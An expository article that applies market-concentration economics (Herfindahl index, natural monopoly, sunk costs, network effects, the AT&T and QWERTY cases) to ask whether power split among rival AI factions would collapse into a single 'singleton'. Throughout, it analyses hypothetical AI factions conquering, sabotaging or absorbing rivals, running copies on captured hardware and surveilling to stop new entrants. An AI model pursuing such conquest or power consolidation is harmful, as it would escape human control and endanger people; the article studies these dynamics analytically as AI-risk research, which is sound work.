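# Market concentration as an analogy for consolidation among rival AI factions

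## The analogy and the terms it uses

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of an industry's sales. Industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how industries get their structure, tries to explain why some industries keep dozens of firms for generations while others shrink to a handful or to one. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have borrowed this reasoning to ask whether power divided among several AI systems with different goals would stay divided or end up entirely with one of them.

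Each party to such a contest is an *AI faction*, meaning one AI system, or a group of systems or copies acting together, that pursues its own goals and controls its own resources. An outcome is *unipolar* if one actor holds decisive power and *multipolar* if several do. Many writers call the sole holder of power a "singleton". Benjamin Ross Hoffman's essay *Paths to singleton* sorts the routes by which AI might lead to either outcome and gives a reason to care about the difference. Under a singleton, almost everything depends on whether that agent's values are compatible with human survival. Among many agents, it may matter more to build institutions that give all of them, including humans, a continuing incentive to cooperate.

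Hoffman also assumes that several powers can become one but that the change can't be reversed, because a singleton would have both the motive and the means to suppress any new rival. If so, even a small annual risk becomes serious over time. A 1 percent chance each year of collapse into a single power comes to about 63 percent over a century. An industry that has kept five firms for thirty years is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for a lasting balance among five AI factions.

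### From firms to factions

The analogy gives each term of market economics a counterpart among AI factions. Some pairs are nearly literal, and others are loose.

| Market term | Counterpart among AI factions | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | AI faction | Fairly literal: each commands resources and acts as a unit |
| Market share | Share of resources or power | Loose: power has no common unit |
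| Entry | A new faction gains resources of its own | Literal |
| Exit | A faction shuts down or loses the means to act | Literal as a count, loose as to what becomes of the assets |
| Economies of scale | Capability costs less per unit as a faction grows | Literal |
| Takeover | Conquest or absorption | Loose: the target need not consent |
| Merger | Union of goals | Loose: firms already have the aim of profit in common |

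Even the first row rests on Hoffman's assumption that agents with the same utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how strongly the agent prefers them, which it tries to satisfy as well as it can) will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. Firms don't coordinate that well, because their managers and employees have careers and interests of their own. Whether copies of an AI system would coordinate better is an empirical question, and much of the later argument depends on the answer.

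Share is a harder term to apply to factions. A firm's market share is measured in sales, and regulators can at least debate where the market's boundaries lie. A faction's share might be a share of computing hardware, money, electricity, weapons or influence over a government, and there is no standard way to convert one into another. A faction with a tenth of the hardware could in principle hold half of the usable force. Saying that a faction has "40 percent of the power" is therefore a simplification made for modeling.

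Takeovers among AI factions differ from corporate takeovers in more than the lack of consent. In Hoffman's simplest model of conflict, each of many agents divides its effort among self-improvement, trade and conquest, and must reserve some for defence. A victor gains all of the loser's resources, so a stronger agent attacks when the expected value of those resources exceeds what the same effort would have earned elsewhere. Among humans, conquest is often not worthwhile because much of a rival's productivity depends on its own skill and labour, which the conqueror cannot simply take. An AI victor could run copies of itself on captured machines and use them about as well as the previous owner did. However, Hoffman notes that a threatened faction could alter its hardware or algorithms to become useless on capture, leaving little worth taking.

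The last pair of terms is the loosest match. Merging companies put their assets under one owner and already share the aim of profit, whereas two AI factions would have to combine different aims. Hoffman describes a negotiated surrender in which the weaker party holds 30 percent of the pair's joint resources, and the stronger modifies itself to want to spend up to that share on the weaker party's goals. The closest business equivalent is a merger paid for in shares, where the target's owners keep a stake in the combined company. Such a union reduces the number of factions by one, but both sets of goals survive in proportion to the bargain, so counting competitors doesn't show how many sets of goals remain.

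### Measuring concentration

Economists' standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. It ranges from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000, for a single firm with the whole market. According to ProMarket (2024), Albert Hirschman and Orris Herfindahl arrived at the index independently. Hirschman used its square root in 1945 to study patterns of trade, and Herfindahl applied the index to the American steel industry in a 1950 doctoral dissertation.

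Take four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

The HHI is easier to interpret when converted into a number of equal-sized firms. If *n* firms are the same size, each has a share of 100/*n* percent, and their HHI is 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. The four unequal firms here are as concentrated as about 3.3 equal ones.

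When two firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, their contribution to the index changes from *a*² + *b*² to (*a* + *b*)², so the index rises by 2*ab*. If the two smallest firms merge, with shares of 20 and 10, the index rises by 400 to 3,400. If the two largest merge instead, it rises by 2,400 to 5,400, which corresponds to fewer than two equal firms even though three firms remain.

The U.S. Department of Justice classifies a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to its *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page. Under *Guideline 1* of the department's 2023 merger guidelines, officials presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share above 30 percent. The companies can rebut this presumption with evidence.

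Those thresholds are of little use for AI factions. Five equal firms already score 2,000, and inequality only raises the score, so any world with five or fewer AI factions counts as highly concentrated. It matters more whether a small number of factions gets smaller, and the HHI can miss this because very different distributions can have nearly the same score. If two factions each hold half of everything, the HHI is 5,000. If one faction holds 70 percent and ten others hold 3 percent each, it is 4,990. The factions in the first case are evenly matched, while in the second one faction is larger than all its rivals combined. The guidelines also allow regulators to count significant competitors instead, which suits markets where the leaders are far ahead of the rest or where shares are hard to measure. Both conditions would probably hold for AI factions.

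### Entry, exit and scale

Entry is the arrival of new competitors, and exit is the disappearance of old ones. Together they determine whether concentration lasts. A firm that drives out its rivals and then raises its prices gives outsiders a reason to enter, and if entry is cheap, the monopoly may be brief. For AI factions, entry could mean that somebody trains a new system or that a group of copies breaks away from its parent. A dominant faction that could detect and stop such attempts would face no new competitors, which is the reasoning behind Hoffman's claim that a singleton lasts.

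A firm can leave a market without being bought. When a firm goes bankrupt, its customers move to the surviving firms, and its machines and staff go to whoever pays for them. The U.S. Department of Justice recognises that a deal can remove a competitor without absorbing it. In its guidelines, it raises similar concerns about a leveraged buyout (a purchase financed largely by debt) that puts the target at serious risk of failure. Sabotage among AI factions would work in the same way, because an attacker that destroys a rival raises its own share of what remains even if it captures nothing.

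An industry has economies of scale when average cost falls as output rises. If a company spends $100 million to develop a program and $1 to serve each customer, its average cost per customer is $11 with 10 million customers and $2 with 100 million. A larger company can therefore charge a price that would put a smaller one out of business. Much the same is true of AI, because a developer pays to train a model once and can then run many copies. But the advantage of further growth shrinks as a company gets larger. Going from 100 million customers to a billion cuts the average cost only from $2 to $1.10. Economies of scale can therefore explain why small firms disappear, but they do not imply that the last two or three large firms must be reduced to one.

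### Waltz's states and firms

Scholars of international relations have already used markets to reason about armed rivals. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, modelled states on firms in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by how power is distributed among them and pays little attention to their internal politics. Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, quotes Waltz's remark that "states, especially big ones, are like major corporations". Tong points out that readers usually trace Waltz's picture to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a government, though the term "state of nature" hardly appears in Waltz's book.

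Waltz borrowed a form of explanation from microeconomics. An economist assumes that firms seek profit, ignores their internal affairs and derives their conduct from the market they face. Waltz assumed that states act as units and want to survive, and derived their conduct from their position among other states. In both cases the units' interactions create a structure that constrains them all. This constraint works through selection. Waltz (1996), in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, describes a competitive economy in which the market eliminates firms that fail to behave as their situation requires, and the rest copy a successful innovator. The theory appeals to writers on AI because nobody knows what goals future AI factions would have, and that ignorance seems to matter less if similarly placed actors behave similarly whatever they are like inside.

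Waltz acknowledged that the two realms differ. He noted that firms help themselves only within limits that governments set, such as laws against shooting a competitor. He also observed that few states die, whereas many firms do. He thought states, perhaps even Uganda, were more likely than Ford or IBM to still exist in a hundred years.

The historical record qualifies that contrast. Fazal's *State Death* reports that about half of the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, which uses broader criteria for statehood, counts 134 states in 1816. Their number fell steeply through accession, conquest and unification to a low in 1912, and has grown rapidly since 1945. An earlier statistical analysis, Fazal's (2004) *State Death in the International System*, found that almost no states died through conquest or occupation after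 1945. It also found that a state's power was only weakly related to its survival, and that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were the most exposed because neither rival could credibly promise to leave them alone.

Waltz was therefore writing after three decades in which states were unusually safe. Fazal attributes this safety largely to a norm against conquest that the United States imposed, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences shifted. This makes Waltz's remark less reassuring when applied to AI factions, since low mortality under a strong enforcer is weak evidence about rivals who have none. The nineteenth century is the better comparison, though its evidence is mixed, since consolidation eliminated a great many states but still left far more than one.

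Jonathan Kirshner, another political scientist, objects to the borrowing itself. *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015) attributes much of structural realism to a misguided adaptation of price theory, and Kirshner (2023), in *Classical Realism in World Politics*, sets out the argument. In a perfectly competitive market each firm is a price-taker, too small to affect the price, and must adapt to it. Great powers are few and large, so they more closely resemble oligopolists, the handful of big sellers in a concentrated market, whose choices help create the pressures they all face. If anything, economic theory suggests that oligopolists gain more by colluding than by competing, but it does not determine what they will do, so predicting their behaviour requires knowing what they want.

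Waltz had already granted much of this in 1996, writing that the relevant theory is that of oligopolistic markets, about which economists can say useful things "but nothing for sure". Waltz and Kirshner therefore disagree less about which kind of market states resemble than about how much anyone can deduce from the resemblance, and Kirshner has the stronger case on that. A world with three or four AI factions would also be an oligopoly. Market theory can help identify pressures on such a group, but confidently predicting whether it will shrink to one requires further premises about what the factions want and what they can do to each other.

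Writers on AI disagree about how far the analogy holds. Robin Hanson, an economist, argues in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that industries have rarely ended in the giant monopolies that Marx and Engels predicted, so AI need not either. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argues that coordination costs keep firms from growing without limit, but that AI systems with the same goals would largely avoid those costs, so an AI system could keep growing past the point where a firm would stop.

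## Natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could. Governments have used this idea since the nineteenth century to justify regulated monopolies in railways, water, gas, electricity and telephones. It is also the most direct economic reason to expect a contest among several parties to end with one, although a cost advantage does not necessarily leave only one survivor.

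### One plant or two

The economist William Baumol gave the modern definition in 1977. As Noam quotes it, a natural monopoly is an industry "in which multifirm production is more costly than production by a monopoly". In symbols, let C(q) be the cost of producing q units. Costs are *subadditive* at a total output Q if

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for every way of splitting Q into q₁ and q₂, and if the same holds for splits among three or more firms.

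Economies of scale are enough to guarantee this. If average cost keeps falling up to Q, a firm that makes only part of Q has a higher average cost than a firm that makes all of it, so splitting production among firms costs more. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the standard case, C(q) = F + cq, in which a firm pays a fixed cost F once and c for each unit. The program that costs $100 million to develop and $1 per customer to supply fits this formula. If two companies each develop such a program and share the customers, they spend $200 million on development instead of $100 million.

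Costs can also be subadditive where average cost is rising. Suppose that a plant costs 100 to build and q² to run, so that C(q) = 100 + q². Average cost falls until the plant makes 10 units, where it is 20 per unit, and rises after that. At 14 units, one plant costs 296 in total, or about 21.1 per unit. Two plants making 7 units each cost 149 apiece, or 298 together, and any uneven split costs more. One plant is still cheaper because running it beyond its most efficient output adds less cost than building another. Two plants become cheaper above √200 (about 14.1) units. At 15 units, for example, one plant costs 325 and two cost 312.5.

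| Total output | One plant | Two equal plants | Three equal plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **200** | 250 | 333.3 |
| 14 | **296** | 298 | 365.3 |
| 15 | 325 | **312.5** | 375 |
| 20 | 500 | **400** | 433.3 |
| 25 | 725 | 512.5 | **508.3** |

With these costs, growth in demand can end a natural monopoly without any change in technology. Between about 14.1 and 24.5 units, the industry is a natural duopoly, meaning that two plants can produce the output more cheaply than any other number. In *Contestable Markets*, Baumol (1982) points out more generally that the same industry may be a natural monopoly at one level of output, a natural duopoly at another, and cheapest with seventy-three firms at a third.

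An industry with costs of the form F + cq remains a natural monopoly however much it grows, but the monopoly matters less as it does. At 10 million customers, a second software company raises the industry's total cost from $110 million to $210 million, or 91 percent. At a billion customers, the increase is from $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion, or 9 percent. Because subadditivity is a yes-or-no property, we can know that an activity is a natural monopoly without knowing whether a second producer would waste a great deal or very little.

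A natural monopoly in several products also requires *economies of scope*, which exist when making the products together costs less than making them separately. Without these, a large firm may have no advantage. Joskow takes an example from the economist William Sharkey, in which making q₁ of one product and q₂ of another costs q₁ + q₂ + (q₁q₂)^(1/3). Eight units of each cost 20 in a single firm, and sixteen of each cost about 38.3, so doubling output less than doubles the cost. But two specialized firms could make the original eight units of each for a total of 16 instead of 20, because the last term is zero when a firm makes only one product.

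### Contestable markets and sunk costs

Subadditivity means that one firm can supply the market at a lower cost than several could. Joskow treats whether a single firm will emerge as a separate question, and points out that in many models of competition, two or more firms stay in business even though each has economies of scale. Predicting that only one firm will remain requires assumptions about how firms enter, compete and leave.

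Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig analysed the most favourable case, a *contestable market*, in which entrants have no disadvantage in technology or reputation and any firm can leave and recover what it spent on entering. An outsider can then make a "hit-and-run" entry, undercutting the existing firms, collecting a profit and leaving before they respond. Wasteful arrangements can't last in such a market. If two firms share an output that one could make for less, an outsider can offer to supply all of it at a slightly lower price. The market therefore ends up with the number of firms that minimizes cost.

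Even so, no particular monopolist is secure. If it charges more than its average cost, another firm replaces it. It may be vulnerable even if it only breaks even. In the example above, a monopolist selling 14 units must charge at least 21.1 per unit to cover its costs. An entrant could make 10 units at 20 each and sell them at 20.5, leaving the monopolist to make the other 4 at 29 each, a price few customers would pay. The entrant profits even though the two firms together would spend 316 to make what one firm had made for 296.

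All of this depends on there being no *sunk costs*, which are costs that a firm cannot recover by selling its assets or putting them to another use. An airline can move an aircraft to another route, but a water company has little other use for a buried pipe. Baumol acknowledged that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. Joskow goes further and calls the theory "an intellectual diversion" that was useful mainly for clarifying why sunk costs matter. In most industries, firms can change their prices much faster than they can build capacity, so an existing firm could cut its price long before a hit-and-run entrant had recovered the cost of its plant. Joskow's objection seems right for industries with long-lived equipment.

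Sunk costs discourage newcomers, but they also keep an unneeded firm in business. Suppose two firms have already built plants to supply the 14 units, and neither can recover the 100 it spent. Running both plants costs 49 + 49 = 98, while making everything in one costs 196. A planner would therefore run both until one wore out, even though it would have been cheaper to build only one in the first place.

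If neither firm can cover its full costs while both remain, the result may be a war of attrition, in which the two push the price down to marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) until one gives up. The survivor then charges a monopoly price, and outsiders stay away because they would have to endure another price war. Joskow writes that such wars occurred repeatedly among early electricity distributors, railways and urban transit lines, and more recently among cable television companies. They are the usual way a natural monopoly is reduced to one firm, and they end because the loser's owners eventually refuse to fund further losses.

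### Long-distance telephony

Technical change can also end a natural monopoly. Economides's *Telecommunications Regulation* reports that the telephone company AT&T took more than 90 percent of US long-distance revenue from the 1930s to 1981. It also owned most of the country's local lines. Its long-distance network originally ran on wires, but microwave radio later replaced most of them over longer distances. Robert Crandall of the Brookings Institution writes in *Regulation* (2002) that microwave reduced both the cost of entry and the economies of scale. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the basic unit of a microwave network was a radio that could handle 12 calls, so a busier network needed more radios and its costs rose with its traffic. Rivals could put up towers about as cheaply as AT&T could.

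New companies still had to fight in court to enter the market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone service, had allowed a newcomer, MCI, to sell dedicated lines to businesses. In 1974 MCI began selling them ordinary long-distance calls without permission. The FCC asked the courts to stop it and lost each time over the next four years. Meanwhile, AT&T used its control of 80 to 85 percent of local lines to obstruct rivals that needed to reach its customers. The Department of Justice sued AT&T under antitrust law late in 1974. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, and the breakup took effect in 1984.

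Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner of the FCC report in *Long Distance Market Shares* (1998) that AT&T's share of long-distance carriers' revenue fell from 90.1 percent in 1984 to 44.5 percent in 1997, while MCI's rose from 4.5 to 19.4 percent. The HHI fell from 8,155 to 2,508, equivalent to going from 1.2 equal-sized firms to about 4. AT&T's traffic still doubled, but its competitors' traffic grew more than tenfold. Economides adds that AT&T's average revenue per minute fell by 62 percent between 1984 and 1996.

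The case shows that a near-monopoly lasting half a century can dissolve within about fifteen years. It is weaker evidence that a change in costs caused this. Regulators had kept long-distance prices far above cost to subsidize local service, and Crandall's article argues that MCI entered because of these prices. When prices are inflated, a firm can enter profitably even if the incumbent could serve the whole market at lower cost.

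Economists also disagreed about whether AT&T had been a natural monopoly. Evans and Heckman (1988), in *Rejoinder—Natural Monopoly and the Bell System*, used data from 1947 to 1977 and rejected the hypothesis that it was one. Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi applied a different statistical method to the same data and claimed to reverse the conclusion. Three decades of data on a single regulated company did not settle whether its costs were subadditive, so confident statements about the costs of future AI factions deserve little trust.

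MCI also needed help from the state. Courts let it into the market, and the Department of Justice separated its largest rival, AT&T, from the local lines on which MCI depended. An AI faction that relied on a stronger rival's networks or power supply would have nobody to appeal to if the rival cut it off. Even with the state's help, the long-distance companies did not stay independent. *The End of the Road for Long-Distance Companies…and Most Telecom Regulation* (Crandall, 2005) describes how AT&T and MCI both accepted merger proposals from the two largest local telephone companies to emerge from the breakup.

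### Spending that grows with the market

Growth in demand makes room for more firms only if the cost of competing stays roughly the same. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why it often doesn't. Technology determines *exogenous* sunk costs, such as the price of an efficient flour mill, while firms choose their *endogenous* sunk costs, such as spending on advertising and research to make customers prefer their product.

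Suppose, to simplify, that each firm needs one plant, which costs $10 million. Sales of $100 million can then support at most ten firms, and sales of $1 billion can support at most a hundred, so a market that grows tenfold can hold ten times as many firms. Now suppose that most customers buy the best product, and that a firm has to spend a tenth of the whole market's sales on research to stay competitive. No more than ten firms can then survive, however large the market becomes. The true limit would be lower, since firms have other costs.

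Spending on a product rises with the size of its market because an improvement costs about the same whether a million people buy the product or a hundred million, but earns far more in the larger market. A firm that keeps its old budget as the market grows loses customers to rivals that spend more. Existing firms therefore spend the extra revenue, which might have supported new firms, on competing with each other.

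Sutton's theory predicts a minimum level of concentration, and an industry can be more concentrated than that for many other reasons. The minimum falls towards zero as the market grows if sunk costs are exogenous, but stays above zero if firms compete through endogenous spending.

Sutton tested this on twenty food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sector suits the test because it includes both heavily advertised brands and plain goods such as salt and sugar, which firms advertise little. Large markets stayed concentrated for advertised goods but could be quite fragmented for plain ones. Sutton supported the statistics with histories of the individual industries, which helps to rule out coincidence in a fairly small sample. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, confirmed most of the predictions with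 data on other businesses. Minimum concentration was lower where sunk costs were exogenous, and it fell faster there as markets grew.

Soft drinks are an example. According to a short business case study, *Coke & Pepsi*, the two companies increased their advertising in the mid-1970s, and their combined market share rose from 54.4 percent in 1970 to 73.2 percent in 1995. Smaller companies, which had fewer sales over which to spread the cost of a campaign, lost market share. But Coke didn't eliminate Pepsi, and Sutton's argument doesn't imply that it should have.

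### Cost and output for an AI faction

For a firm, cost is money and output is what it sells. A faction's costs would be the hardware, energy and effort it uses, which are measurable in principle. Its output is harder to define. The formula works reasonably well if the output is something any faction could use, such as a chip design or a scientific result. Research is then a fixed cost, and two factions that separately make the same discovery each incur it. Training an AI model is also a fixed cost, but *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) and *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disagree about whether this pushes the AI industry towards monopoly.

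The formula doesn't work if output means progress towards a faction's own goals. Subadditivity compares one producer with several that make the *same* total output. If a telephone company closes, its customers can buy the same calls from another, but when a faction shuts down, nobody else pursues its goals unless it has struck a bargain such as the negotiated surrender that Hoffman describes. Without a bargain, the surviving faction hasn't produced the combined output with fewer resources, because the other faction's share is no longer produced. Even with a bargain, one faction that pursued two unlike aims might resemble the firm in Sharkey's example, which gained from size but would have done better as two specialists.

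In the textbook formula for natural monopoly, a firm's cost depends only on how much it makes, but a faction's defence costs depend on what its rivals can do. Suppose two factions each spend 100 on the same research and 30 on guarding against each other, for a total of 260. A single faction could do the research for 100 and perhaps spend 10 on watching for new challengers, saving 150. Avoiding duplicate research accounts for 100 of that saving. The other 50 is a cost of rivalry, which the formula leaves out. The formula may therefore understate how much cheaper one faction would be than two.

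Surveillance may be more like gas distribution. Joskow distinguishes economies of scale from economies of density. A gas company might exhaust its economies of scale at, say, 3 million customers, but it would still be wasteful to lay two sets of pipes under the same street. This produces many local monopolies side by side, with no tendency towards a single national one. Similarly, a second faction monitoring the same computer networks might use a lot of resources and add little information, which would favour one watcher per region. If watching any part of the network required watching all of it, however, this would favour a single watcher for the whole world.

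Sutton's argument carries over better than the others, because a faction's spending on research and defence is endogenous in the same sense: the amount it needs depends on how much its rivals spend. A richer world would therefore not necessarily have room for more factions, since a newcomer would have to match programs that had also grown. This is a good reason to expect few factions, but not to expect only one.

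The analogy lacks a way for the second faction to disappear. An inefficient firm closes because its customers leave, it can't pay its bills and its owners stop covering the losses. A faction that controls its own hardware and power supply may need no customers, so inefficiency would only slow its growth. Suppose two equal factions grow at 10 and 8 percent a year. After fifty years the slower one has about 29 percent of their combined resources, but it is 47 times its original size. AT&T similarly lost half its market share while its traffic doubled.

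A faction would also have more reason than a firm to hold out in a war of attrition. Investors who close a failing company can put their remaining money into something else, but a faction that gives up its resources can no longer pursue any goal, so it would accept losses that shareholders would not. The larger faction might offer the smaller one part of the savings in return for shutting down, but the smaller one would need some assurance that it would receive its share once it could no longer resist. Otherwise the larger faction would have to remove it by force. Whether it could do so depends on the strength of the smaller faction's defences, which a cost function does not measure.

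## Network effects and tipping

A market can also end up with a single product because of what customers want, even if large producers have no cost advantage. A product has a *network effect* if it is worth more to each user the more others use it. A market *tips* if a small lead in share leads to further gains until one product has nearly the whole market.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) sets out the standard theory. A network effect is direct if users reach one another through the product, as they do with telephones. It is indirect if having more users improves the supply of something that goes with the product. A popular computer gets more software, for example, because programmers prefer to write for machines that many people own. Some antitrust scholars see user data as a network effect in AI, but Goldstein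 and Salib dispute this.

Buyers often have to choose a product before they know how many others will choose it. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and the firm does dominate. With the same costs and tastes, different expectations can leave several firms in the market.

Katz and Shapiro derived a condition for monopoly. Let A be the most that anyone would pay, above the cost of production, for a product with no other users, and let v(A) be what a network of A users is worth to each of them. One firm can hold the whole market if v(A) is at least A. A rival that nobody expects to attract users then can't sell even at cost. But an outcome in which every firm has an equal share also always exists, so strong network effects make monopoly possible but not inevitable.

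### When a lead grows

A simple model of two products gives a sharper condition. Suppose users' tastes lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with product A at 0 and product B at 1. A user at point x loses t·x by using A and t(1 − x) by using B, so t is the strength of taste. Let n be the value of a network that includes everybody. If a share s of users had A in the last round, A's network is worth n·s and B's is worth n(1 − s). At equal prices, a user chooses A if

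n·s − t·x > n(1 − s) − t(1 − x).

Setting the two sides equal gives the position of the user who is indifferent. Everyone on A's side of that point chooses A, so the point is also A's new share, s′:

s′ − ½ = (n/t)(s − ½).

Each round therefore multiplies the leader's margin above 50 percent by n/t. If A starts with 60 percent of users, its share changes as follows.

| Round | A's share if n/t = 0.8 | A's share if n/t = 1.5 |
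|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 58% | 65% |
| 2 | 56.4% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 55.1% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 54.1% | 100% |

The market tips if n is greater than t. In that case, even the user who likes B most would rather join everyone else on A than use B alone. The size of the initial lead affects only how fast the market tips. At n/t = 1.5, a product that starts with 51 percent of users takes the whole market in ten rounds, compared with four for a product with a larger lead.

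The same model can describe how a leader falls. Suppose A has every user, and B improves until it is worth q more than A. Nobody switches as long as q is less than n − t, because B's advantage doesn't make up for its lack of users. Once q exceeds n − t, B wins a few users, which makes it more attractive to the next ones, until A has none left. With n = 1.5, t = 1 and q = 0.6, A's share falls from 100 percent to 95, 87.5, 76, 59, 34 and then zero. Goldstein and Salib give the example of MySpace, a social network that collapsed rapidly after Facebook entered the market.

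### Chance and lock-in

The early leader wins in this model, but the model doesn't explain how it got its lead. The economist W. Brian Arthur attributed such leads to chance. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them happen to drive on one side, everyone else follows, so an event as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment might determine which side they all use.

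Arthur (1989) made the argument precise in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. People arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose a person's favourite is worth 5.5 units more to them than the alternative, and every earlier adopter adds 1 unit to the value of the technology they chose. Once A is 6 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow, which Arthur called *lock-in*.

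Until one technology gets 6 ahead, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. One technology is certain to get that far ahead eventually, which takes 36 arrivals on average. If A is 3 ahead, it has a 75 percent chance of winning. An observer who knew everybody's preferences but not the order of arrival could not predict the winner at the start.

Lock-in is certain here only because the benefit of more adopters grows without limit. If users could add at most 4 units to a technology's value, nobody would give up a favourite worth 5.5 units more, and both technologies would survive. Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional user adds less than the one before. This seems more realistic for most products, since someone who can already telephone a billion people gains little from a few more.

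### What stops a market from tipping

Differences in taste already limit tipping in the model, since a higher t lowers n/t. Goldstein and Salib point out that TikTok, X, Pinterest and YouTube exist alongside Facebook despite its enormous user base. Each offers something different enough to keep its own users.

Many people also use several of these services, a practice economists call *multi-homing*. If a fraction h of users join both networks, they add equally to each, and only the remaining users can make one network larger than the other, so the multiplier falls to n(1 − h)/t. A market with n/t = 1.5 therefore stops tipping once more than a third of users join both. Suppliers can multi-home too. Corts and Lederman describe video game developers releasing a title on several consoles to spread its fixed cost, so additional owners of one console can lead to more games for its rivals.

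Compatibility has a similar effect. If each user of A gets a fraction c of the usual benefit from each user of B, and B's users get the same fraction from A's, the multiplier is n(1 − c)/t. Telephone companies that connect each other's calls have a c close to 1, so a customer has little reason to prefer the largest. In Katz and Shapiro's model, an equal split of the market is the only possible outcome when all products are compatible.

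Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility with rivals' products, while smaller firms tend to favour it. A leading firm can often block a common standard, because every firm that would use the standard must agree to it. It has less control over adapters, which a rival can build alone. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. Farrell and Klemperer, who surveyed this research, concluded that firms probably choose incompatibility too often and recommended public policies that favour compatibility.

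Finally, congestion limits tipping because it makes a network worse as it fills up. If crowding reduces each user's benefit by k times the network's share, the multiplier becomes (n − k)/t. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because engineers use the best dam sites first, so other sources of electricity keep part of the market.

### Consoles and bond futures

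It is hard to tell from market shares alone whether a market has tipped, because a popular product may simply be better. *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta, 2007) addresses this problem by comparing a market with a simulated version of it. The model includes two makers of video game consoles, developers who write more games for the console with more owners, and consumers who look ahead. The researchers fitted it to data from the 32/64-bit generation of consoles, sold in the 1990s, and then varied the strength of the network effect.

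In the simulation, the network effect raised the leading console's expected share of all consoles in use by at least 23 percentage points after 25 periods. This result depended on consumers' foresight, as the market tipped if they valued a benefit next month at 90 percent of the same benefit today, but not if they valued it less. The exact figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that expectations can determine whether a market tips.

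A dominant network lost its position in the trading of Bund futures, which are contracts to buy or sell German government bonds at a set price on a later date. Traders prefer a busy exchange because a large order there moves the price less, but during the 1990s all trading in the contract moved from LIFFE, an exchange in London, to its newer rival DTB in Frankfurt. In *Competition between Exchanges*, Cantillon and Yin (2010) tracked every firm that belonged to either exchange monthly from 1990 to 1999 and estimated what made membership worthwhile.

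Membership of the exchanges shifted gradually, even as trading in the Bund contract tipped to Frankfurt. Cantillon and Yin attribute 83 to 90 percent of the extra profit from membership to things unrelated to the Bund, such as the other products on offer. The same firms could therefore have good reason to support two exchanges while sending all their orders for one product to one of them. Even trading in a single product need not tip. Cantillon and Yin (2011), in *Competition between exchanges*, describe it as a puzzle that trading in the same security often stays split between several venues.

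DTB got its first volume from German banks. It then attracted traders who cared less about how busy an exchange was, and recruited more firms that had belonged to neither exchange. Cantillon and Yin estimate that multi-homing, firms' ability to belong to both exchanges, delayed DTB's victory by a few years, because members of both kept sending business to London. Multi-homing can therefore protect an incumbent as well as a challenger by slowing tipping.

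The cause of the reversal is less clear. In an earlier draft, Cantillon and Yin (2007) attributed it mainly to DTB's wider reach, which came from electronic trading and access across the European Union. By 2010 the estimated effect of that access on membership was marginal. Such reversals also seem rare. Jones (2015) wrote in *Battle Of The Bund II At A Cinema Near You Soon* that derivatives markets had seen nothing similar since.

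### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that the typewriter industry had settled on "the wrong system". At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals offered other layouts. Then touch typing appeared, and the first touch typists used QWERTY. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. Manufacturers adapted because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily relearn their skill. David cited wartime U.S. Navy experiments in which typists who switched to the later Dvorak layout repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days.

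Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) is a shorter account. In the Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard gained 75 percent in speed, and 18 who took further training on QWERTY gained 28 percent. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

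In a government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. They then improved more slowly than ten comparable typists who took extra training on QWERTY. This is good evidence against retraining existing typists, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, because the cost of retraining is part of David's explanation for lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis also cite ergonomic studies that found a difference of a few percentage points between the layouts, which is more direct evidence about their quality.

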